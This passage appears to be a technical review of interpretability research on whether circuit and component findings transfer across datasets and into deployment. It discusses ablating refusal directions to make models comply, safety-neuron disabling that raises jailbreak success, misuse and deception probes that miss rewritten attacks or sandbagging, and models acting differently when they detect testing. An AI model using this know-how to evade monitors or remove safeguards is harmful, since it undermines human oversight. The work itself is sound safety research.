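This problem arose early with single neurons. Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for neurons in BERT's final layer, using four corpora, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card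 or a walkie-talkie. Each corpus suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings were unrelated.

Neuron 221 was not unusual among the neurons examined, which had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets had been chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents something, since random directions produce one about as often.

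Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and nearby sentences have similar content. Within each corpus, the top sentences in any direction therefore tend to come from one small neighbourhood and resemble one another. Some neurons did have a more general meaning. In 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, depending on the corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation. Only 5.9% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, though that is about twice the share expected by chance.

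They advised researchers to test interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this by drawing each set of prompts from at least two sections of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. It also studies neurons that promote one particular next token, because the role of such neurons should depend less on context. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

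### How much circuits share across examples

In five models, Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. Each circuit contained the 10% of components with the highest scores. They then measured what share of each circuit consisted of components that recur in at least half of the task's examples. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for single neurons. The component scores came from EAP-IG, which combines attribution patching with integrated gradients. RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, gave medians of 78.4% and 4.5%.

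The high figure for heads and blocks partly reflects how few of them there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit has 23. Of the 234, 26 are MLP blocks. MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the recurring EAP-IG circuit in the two Gemma models. If each example's circuit consisted of 23 of the 26 MLP blocks, any two examples would share at least 20, whatever the task.

Such circuits are not specific to a task. With EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more damage than zeroing random components of the same types, so the components matter, but for nearly every task. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. So a ranking of large components can be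 stable because the top ones are general-purpose.

Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same example had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

### Resampling and rephrasing

Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, which redraw prompts from the same dataset with replacement, 0.799 for paraphrases, and 0.790 for newly generated datasets. These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that sampling noise matters more than wording. Paraphrased and new datasets also contain sampling noise, and the paraphrase average omits one of the three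 tasks, subject–verb agreement, because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

Many of the bootstrap circuits were also poor explanations of the model. On average, they gave a different answer from the full network on 44% of examples, compared with 15% for the paraphrase circuits. Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

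Part of the noise comes from estimating effects with gradients. The standard deviation of attribution-patching estimates often exceeds their mean, while for exact effects it is about half the mean. Wu and colleagues reduce this noise with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in steps and weights the gradient at each step equally, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Wu and colleagues found that CEAP's circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

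Changing the settings can affect a circuit more than resampling does. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combines scores across examples and which replacement activations it uses. The new circuit's overlap with the old one was 0.086.

### Three explanations and the tests that separate them

Suppose we find one circuit in a network using corpus P and a different one using corpus Q. The weights are the same, but the network may compute the answer differently on Q because inputs from Q activate parts that inputs from P don't. An example is the Llama head that matters for code but hardly at all for Wikipedia text.

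Alternatively, the circuits may contain interchangeable parts. If heads A and B both copy the right name and either is enough, a method that removes components one at a time can delete A, which makes B indispensable. With slightly different inputs, it may delete B instead. The remaining possibility is noise in the estimated scores of borderline components.

| Test | Different computation | Interchangeable parts | Estimation noise |
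|---|---|---|---|
| Extract circuits repeatedly from P and from Q | Less overlap between P and Q than within each | Low overlap possible even within P | As much overlap between P and Q as within each |
| Use more prompts or exact effects | Difference remains | Difference may remain | Difference shrinks |
| Run the circuit from P on inputs from Q | Worse than Q's own circuit | About as good | About as good, on average |
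| Remove the parts that differ, separately and together | Each part matters on its own inputs | Little damage separately, much more together | Little damage either way |

The main test of whether two circuits compute differently is to run each one on the corpus used to find the other. The drop in performance has to exceed the variation between repeated extractions, and the circuits should be of similar size, since a larger circuit may do better simply because it includes more of the network. If the circuits transfer, removing all the parts that differ between them at once can distinguish interchangeable parts from noise.

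Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits. Noise can't produce such a grouping, but an overlap comparison alone can't rule out that the two groups use different but interchangeable parts. They also describe a case where they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage a plural verb on another, and the model favoured the singular instead. That is more direct evidence that the mechanisms differ, but it is only one case.

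### Many circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits can perform the same computation. Their models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, the answer is D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common in the training text, and added a control condition that sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. The task was the same in every condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in total. They used ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

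Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models but never more than 0.032. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore also appeared between repeated extractions from the same band. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of its three extractions.

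The connections that ACDC selected in all five conditions form a strict core. On its own, this core kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but 14% in the largest. Adding the connections selected in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found in a single condition contributed almost nothing. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised by frequency but don't perform correspondingly different computations.

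Another of their tests is weaker than it first appears. They added each band's "band-specific" connections to the strict core, and accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the band itself. But these gains close the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and connections found in only one condition can't do that. The added sets therefore seem to include many connections that most bands share, which makes broad transfer much less surprising.

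Their interchange test is also less informative than its scores suggest. They replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. Models with more than 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time. These scores come from the best layer for each model, which was the last layer in two models and near the end in the others. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so copying the stream doesn't show how the model found it.

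Circuits also transferred unevenly between frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare tokens contain more connections. On subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The explanation is plausible, but comparing circuits of equal size would test it more directly.

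### The positive control and statistical power

Circuits may seem to do the same thing only because the tests can't detect a difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to give an answer memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the later layers impaired only copying, and removing the MLP blocks from the same layers impaired only the memorised answers.

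The tests detected the two mechanisms in all six models. The mean overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The control therefore shows that the tests can detect complete separation in small models, but not that they would detect partial separation in a pretrained model.

For the copying task, the tests had an 80% chance (their statistical power) of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and was statistically significant in all five models.

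Makou and colleagues regard this advantage as a side effect of resample ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation and isn't significant under mean ablation. However, under zero ablation the added connections raised accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, which leaves almost no room for an advantage. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling but too variable to be significant. The results are consistent with mostly shared computation and some specialisation by frequency.

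The replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Gains on other bands were 94% to 99% as large as on the original band, and only one model had a significant advantage (1.9 points) on its own band. The study covers one family of models and one kind of input variation. It doesn't distinguish between uses of the same connection at different token positions, or between different features inside a component. Frequency did affect how late the models settled on an answer, which happened 78% to 90% of the way through their layers on rare tokens, compared with 61% to 72% on common tokens.

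### When circuits fail to transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a circuit can work well on a whole dataset and still combine several mechanisms. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task that asks which object is in which box, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

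They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or kind of words, and tested pairs of variants in three models. Each circuit contained 5% of the network's connections. They counted a transfer as a failure if one variant's circuit scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the sampling noise.

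| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 when the question was about that object but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Circuits for the repeated-sequence task, which resembles the copying task of Makou and colleagues, transferred in every case. The two studies are therefore compatible, and whether a changed circuit indicates a changed mechanism seems to depend on the task and on what varies in the inputs.

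The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret. One variant may use everything the other does and more, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap. Circuit size can't explain the asymmetry, because all the circuits have the same number of connections. But a harder variant may need more connections than that, in which case its circuit would leave out some of the ones it uses. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

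Rai and colleagues group examples with similar connection scores and extract a circuit for each group, to avoid averaging over different mechanisms. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether the resulting circuits differ in faithfulness.

Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Other studies also show how misleading overlap can be:

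- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from two datasets in Qwen 3 4B. Their overlap was low because one circuit was much smaller, yet 8,594 of its 8,836 connections were also in the larger one.
- *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a method whose circuit for the indirect-object task is as faithful as those from other methods but contains none of the heads usually associated with the task.
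- *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that circuits for different cyclic sequences, such as months and musical notes, can have little overlap and still support repair across tasks.

### Do different circuits make the same mistakes?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that different circuits are usually interchangeable. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than 4% of their connections. The most common summary of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers (41.1%), and the next most common placed it in the late layers (28.5%). The output metric had the largest effect on these summaries. The choice between two versions of the prompts had a much smaller effect, and the sample of prompts had almost none.

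Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and were right about half the time, so a low kappa is unsurprising. But kappa was also below 0.05 among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and made their few errors on different examples. These circuits aren't exact substitutes, but they could still share a mechanism and make different mistakes because of the connections each one omits.

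The same correction weakens a result from Makou and colleagues. In models above 70 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and the circuits' average accuracy on their own band was 88% to 96%, depending on the model. Two circuits this accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so the observed agreement is little evidence of a shared mechanism.

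### Testing every subset of a group

Removing parts separately and together is practical for small groups. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The study follows up an example from an essay in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that many individual neurons are already interpretable. In that example, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

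Yavuz used three smaller models and questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question, here one about the main character. This made the model prefer the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28, replacing the activations of either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to change the preference.

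A simpler explanation than redundancy is that when the model only slightly prefers the right answer, several separate subsets of neurons can each do enough to change its answer. Such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's preference was weak, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. With true backups, replacing either part alone would do little, and replacing both would have more than the sum of their effects. Instead, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets well, and the combined effects were usually somewhat smaller than the sum.

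When Yavuz reworded a question, the effects of the neuron subsets kept nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other questions, the neuron groups had only about a tenth of their original effect. A circuit of single neurons can therefore be reliable for one fact but reveal little about how the model answers similar questions.

Another experiment shows how a transfer test can mislead. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B by zero ablation on questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on those questions and by 24% on new ones, so the effect transferred. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on the neurons' constant output, and there was no sign that they carried information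 about particular cities.

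## Which findings carry over to deployment

Whether a finding holds on the deployment distribution Q depends on the exact claim. Yavuz's capital-city neurons also mattered on new questions, but claiming that they store capitals would have been wrong even for the original questions.

### Four claims and what they need

The claim that a component matters is the easiest to carry over, because it requires only that changing the component changes f on some of the inputs. If inputs like those in the probe corpus make up a known share of deployment, the mixture bound guarantees that V_i in deployment is at least that share of its value on the probe corpus, though the same guarantee does not hold for T_i. If the probe prompts never occur in deployment, the researcher has to repeat the intervention on prompts that do.

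The claim that a component does not matter covers every input, including kinds missing from the corpus used to test it. Even a random sample of deployed prompts can miss exceptions. If none of 500 such prompts shows an effect, up to 0.6% of all deployed prompts could still show one, at 95% confidence. For a service that handles a million prompts a day, that is up to 6,000 prompts daily.

A finding that one component matters more than another is sure to carry over to deployment only if the difference in importance is too large for the change of inputs to reverse. On real text, few differences are large enough for the density-ratio bound to guarantee this, so in practice the researcher has to compare the components on deployed inputs or on a reweighted corpus.

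Saying that a circuit carries out a behaviour implies that the rest of the network isn't needed for it. Like any claim that a component doesn't matter, this may be false for inputs that weren't tested, so the finding needs to be tested again on inputs from deployment.

Practical uses often rely on more than one of these claims:

| Use | What has to be true | What to test on deployed inputs |
|---|---|---|
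| Locating refusal | The component affects refusal | Whether changing it still changes refusal |
| Editing a stored fact | The chosen layer matters for this fact, and the edit doesn't affect others | The fact in other wordings, and unrelated facts |
| Monitoring activations | The activation separates harmful from harmless inputs | Missed cases and false alarms |
| Deleting a part | The part doesn't matter, alone or together with other deleted parts | Every kind of input the model must still handle |

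An average over many facts can identify the wrong component to edit, because a component's importance can vary widely between kinds of fact, as it does for GPT-2 small's first MLP block. Monitoring only requires a component's activation to correlate with what is being detected. Unlike the other uses, it doesn't require the component to affect the output. But a change of inputs can break the correlation even if the network's mechanism stays the same.

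### Refusal in other languages

Researchers find a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. If they then remove the part of every activation that lies along this direction, the model largely stops refusing.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tests whether a refusal direction extracted from one language works in others. The researchers translated English prompts into 13 languages, extracted each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and tested it on 572 harmful prompts per language. Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language where the models normally refuse. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect in three models, with compliance rates near or above 90%. In Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B already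 complied with 57% of harmful requests, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three languages that have less training text. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova therefore measured each effect as a share of the largest possible increase,

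(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

The English direction worked well in all four languages, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no positive effect on their own languages. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from these two languages don't reliably change refusal anywhere is stronger than the compliance rates support. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, which is 63% of the possible increase, and in English from 5% to 33%. Scores for Bashkir as a target are also sensitive to small changes, because compliance there can rise by only 12 points. The Belarusian direction's score of 0.13 in Bashkir corresponds to a rise of less than two points.

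The model seldom refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in those languages probably has little to do with refusal. Yet adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The direction can therefore affect refusal in both languages, even though a search using only their own prompts fails to find it. To locate a behaviour, a researcher needs a corpus in which the model exhibits it.

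Evidence on single neurons is less favourable to transfer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored neurons in the attention layers by how much the output changes when a neuron is switched off, in *Who Transfers Safety?* For each language, they selected the 3% of neurons in each layer that scored highest on 802 jailbreak prompts, then removed those that were also in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary prompts. The remaining neurons are that language's safety neurons. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark after the researchers disabled either all of a language's safety neurons or only those it shares with English. The first set of figures averages all the languages tested, and the second leaves out English.

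| Model and neurons disabled | Intact model | Random neurons disabled | Safety neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, each language's own | 15.6 | 15.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, shared with English | 18.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, each language's own | 30.2 | 31.5 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shared with English | 34.3 | 34.4 | 40.7 |

Disabling the shared neurons raised the success rate by only 9 and 6 points, compared with 26 and 37 for the full sets, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. The shared sets are smaller, so each of their neurons may still matter a lot. But much of the effect appears to depend on neurons that a search in English would miss.

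Measuring how much neurons overlap between languages also doesn't replace intervening on them. *Safety Kernel* (2026) keeps only the neurons that rank highly in every language studied, then suppresses them, because consistent selection alone doesn't establish what they do. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports only moderate overlap between languages in vision-language models, but intervening on one language's neurons still improved safety in others.

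### Monitoring activations

Developers also detect misuse by training a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from activations the model has already computed. Running it takes far less compute than running a second language model on every conversation. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, but it is unrelated to the probe corpus.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were trained only on short prompts. The researchers then tested the classifiers on attack requests hidden in very long prompts filled with computer code. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote as stories to avoid detection.

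| Classifier | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention, weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 44.8 |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 |

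Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful request until it hardly affects the score. Taking the maximum avoids this, but longer prompts are then more likely to contain a token that triggers a false alarm. Averaging over short windows is a good compromise that also avoids training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. But it barely improved detection of the rewritten attacks, so a classifier that withstands one change of inputs may still fail under another.

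Changing the source of the prompts can reduce accuracy as much as changing their length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sets was above 98% for all seven models, but the classifiers detected only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a different benchmark.

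To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the wording around it, so a request for bomb-making instructions became one about bread. The classifier for Gemma-3-4B labelled about three quarters of the harmless versions of one benchmark as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased these prompts, it labelled 83% of them correctly, which shows that it had relied heavily on phrasing.

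Some of the loss on HarmBench may come from a badly placed cut-off, which a developer could adjust. *Latent Undertow* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. It trains classifiers on 28 of 29 datasets at a time and tests them on the one left out. The best type of classifier averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets, against 0.998 on familiar ones. This drop is much smaller than the one on HarmBench, though the more varied training data may also have helped.

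A classifier's weights can be as misleading as a ranking of components. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Classifiers trained on those tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception.

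Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation. Using labelled examples from the target test, they found 8 to 15 directions that transferred well, raising the sandbagging score to 0.832. Choosing the directions with the largest weights in the role-play classifier gave no improvement over using all of them, because the directions that mattered most for role-play were not the ones that worked on the target test. A language model that chose directions from their descriptions, without any target data, recovered 78% of the possible gain on the harder insider-trading test but only 25% on sandbagging.

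Good transfer results are weak evidence that a finding will carry over to deployment if the test inputs are too similar to the training inputs. In *Rift* (2026), a deception classifier transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but the prompts for all three subjects used the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the classifier may have learned the template.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports more realistic changes, most of which did little harm. Its classifiers use the activations of a model called Beam on records of agents using software tools. Training on simulated tool responses instead of real ones lowered the detection score by 0.012, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.025 to a gain of 0.001. Five of six changes of this kind moved the score by at most 0.012. The exception was training on records generated by a DeepSeek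 model and testing on records generated by Beam. Adding data from deployment and outside vendors still improved detection on new records from those sources, so deployment data remained useful despite good transfer within one collection.

### When the model represents being tested

A model may process two corpora differently because one looks like a test, even when they match in language, length, topic and format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses 16 pairs of short statements, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", to extract a direction that distinguishes tests from real use. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each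 model's responses, and its scores were only weakly related to the internal signal. Reading the responses is therefore a poor way to check whether a model represents its inputs as tests.

A classifier that seems to distinguish tests from deployment can rely largely on formatting. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a classifier on benchmark questions and casual user requests. It labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests when they were formatted like benchmark questions. Training on tests and user requests in both formats reduced this to 7.2%. However, nearly all the user requests came from one collection of conversations, so the second classifier may have learned to recognise that collection rather than deployment in general.

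*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the signal is more than formatting. When prompts were reworded, Gemma2-9B's accuracy at saying whether it was being tested fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But a classifier trained on its activations for the original prompts still separated reworded test prompts from reworded non-test prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

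They also showed in Llama-3.1-8B that such a direction can affect safety. Pushing activations along it in three layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points on 200 prompts, while random directions had no such effect. The model became safer when pushed towards "deployment" and less safe when pushed towards "evaluation". *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the opposite result in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic's researchers found that suppressing evaluation awareness sometimes increased misaligned responses. We therefore can't assume that models generally behave better when they are tested, but in both cases the signal affected the model's behaviour.

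A small example shows what this can do to a ranking. Let e be 1 when the model represents the input as a test and 0 otherwise, and let

f = e x_1 + (1 − e) x_2,

where x_1 and x_2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If every probe prompt looks like a test, T_1 is 1 and T_2 is 0. In deployment, where e is 0, the values are reversed. The distributions of x_1 and x_2 haven't changed, and e itself has an index of zero on both corpora because it never varies within either. Reweighting the probe prompts by topic or length can't help, since none of them has e = 0.

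Activations depend only on the input, so the two corpora must differ somewhere in their text. But they may differ in something researchers rarely measure, such as how contrived a scenario seems. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that models can readily identify current deception tests as artificial, so this is a particular concern for findings about deception. Researchers can address it directly by including real deployed conversations in the probe corpus. They can also push activations along the test direction and see whether the ranking changes.

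### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. It covers any combination of up to r edits to the corpus, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The method works with any procedure for finding circuits:

1. Create 1,000 random subsamples of the corpus by deleting each example with probability p.
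2. Find a circuit on each subsample, and count how often it includes each component.
3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if the counts show, with 99.9% confidence, that its inclusion rate exceeds a threshold τ. Certify it as outside the circuit if its exclusion rate exceeds τ.
4. Abstain on all other components and leave them out of the circuit.

The number of edits covered is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

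The formula follows from the random deletions. Edits can affect only the subsamples that contain an edited example. A share p^r of the subsamples contains none of the r edited examples, so the edits can change an inclusion rate by at most 1 − p^r. A component whose inclusion rate starts above τ therefore stays in at least half of the circuits if τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, which rearranges to the formula.

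For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per class with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. For GPT-2 small, they used 100 prompts per task and much higher deletion rates, and reported r values from 8 to 59.

According to the theorem, the certified decisions don't change, but the proof shows only that the majority decision doesn't. With r = 1, one edit could lower a component's inclusion rate from 96% to 56%. The component would still be in most of the circuits, but a researcher who repeated the whole procedure on the edited corpus would abstain on it.

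The largest values of r are also doubtful. They use p = 0.99, so a subsample drawn from 100 prompts contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of subsamples are empty. No component could then pass a threshold of 85% or more unless the procedure also selected it from empty subsamples. Redrawing the empty subsamples would avoid this, but the formula for r would no longer apply. The r values of 8 and 9 don't have this problem, because their subsamples contain five prompts on average.

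Certification can be fast. Anani and colleagues found one circuit in an image model in about 1 second and certified it in 2.4 seconds by saving each image's scores and reusing them in every subsample. Without this shortcut, certification took about 1,000 times as long as finding one circuit. The shortcut needs scores that can be computed separately for each example, so it wouldn't work for a method such as ACDC, which decides whether to keep each connection after removing others.

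Even a valid certificate covers much smaller changes to the data than deployment can bring. One edit changes 2% of a 50-image corpus, while deployment may replace every example. Drawing a new sample from the same source may also replace every example, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary resampling either. The guarantee also applies only to which components the procedure selects, and a circuit with the same components can still fail on new inputs.

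Anani and colleagues separately tested certified circuits on new inputs from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. A circuit that does so much better than the full model doesn't faithfully represent how the model handles these images. Certification is more useful for removing borderline components than as evidence about deployment.

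### A checking procedure

The following steps test whether a finding about a component's importance holds in deployment. They apply once the researcher has fixed the output metric and the replacement rule and has at least a small sample of inputs from deployment.

1. **Measure the noise.** Split the probe corpus into random halves many times and score every component on each half. If s is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the halves, the score on the full corpus has a standard error of s/2.
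2. **Compare several corpora.** Use the same metric and replacement rule on each, and report V_i or the squared swap effect, so that changes in D don't affect the comparison. A difference counts only if it exceeds the noise.
3. **Reweight towards deployment.** Weight the prompts to match the mix of languages, topics and lengths in the deployed sample, and report how many equally weighted prompts the result is worth.
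4. **Look for rare inputs.** Include code, uncommon languages, very long prompts and real conversations, even if they are a tiny part of deployment. For any component that seems unimportant, also search for inputs that activate it strongly.
5. **Test what the components do.** Intervene on deployed inputs, and run any circuit on them alongside one of equal size found there. Before deleting several components, test the effect of removing them together.
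6. **Report a range.** Give the lowest and highest score and rank for each component, with the inputs that produced them.

The table shows the procedure applied to five components. The numbers are invented. They are squared swap effects on a logit difference, and each prompt keeps the same donor. In the reweighted column, the second corpus has a weight of 30%.

| Component | Probe corpus | Standard error | Second corpus | Reweighted | Code | Range of ranks |
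|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1–2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1–4 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.9 | 1–4 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 5 |

A, B and C matter on every set of inputs tested. A matters at least twice as much as C on all of them, so that comparison is fairly safe. The order of B and C is unreliable, because the two are too close to separate on the probe corpus and B falls below C on code. C ranks third on every set, but this is partly luck, since another sample of the probe corpus could easily have put it second.

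Without the code prompts, D and E would both have seemed safe to delete. If 2% of deployment prompts are about code, D's average effect is still only 0.09, well below C's, but D is the most important of the five components whenever a user asks about code. An engineer should keep D but could reasonably try deleting E after checking that no other kind of input activates it strongly.
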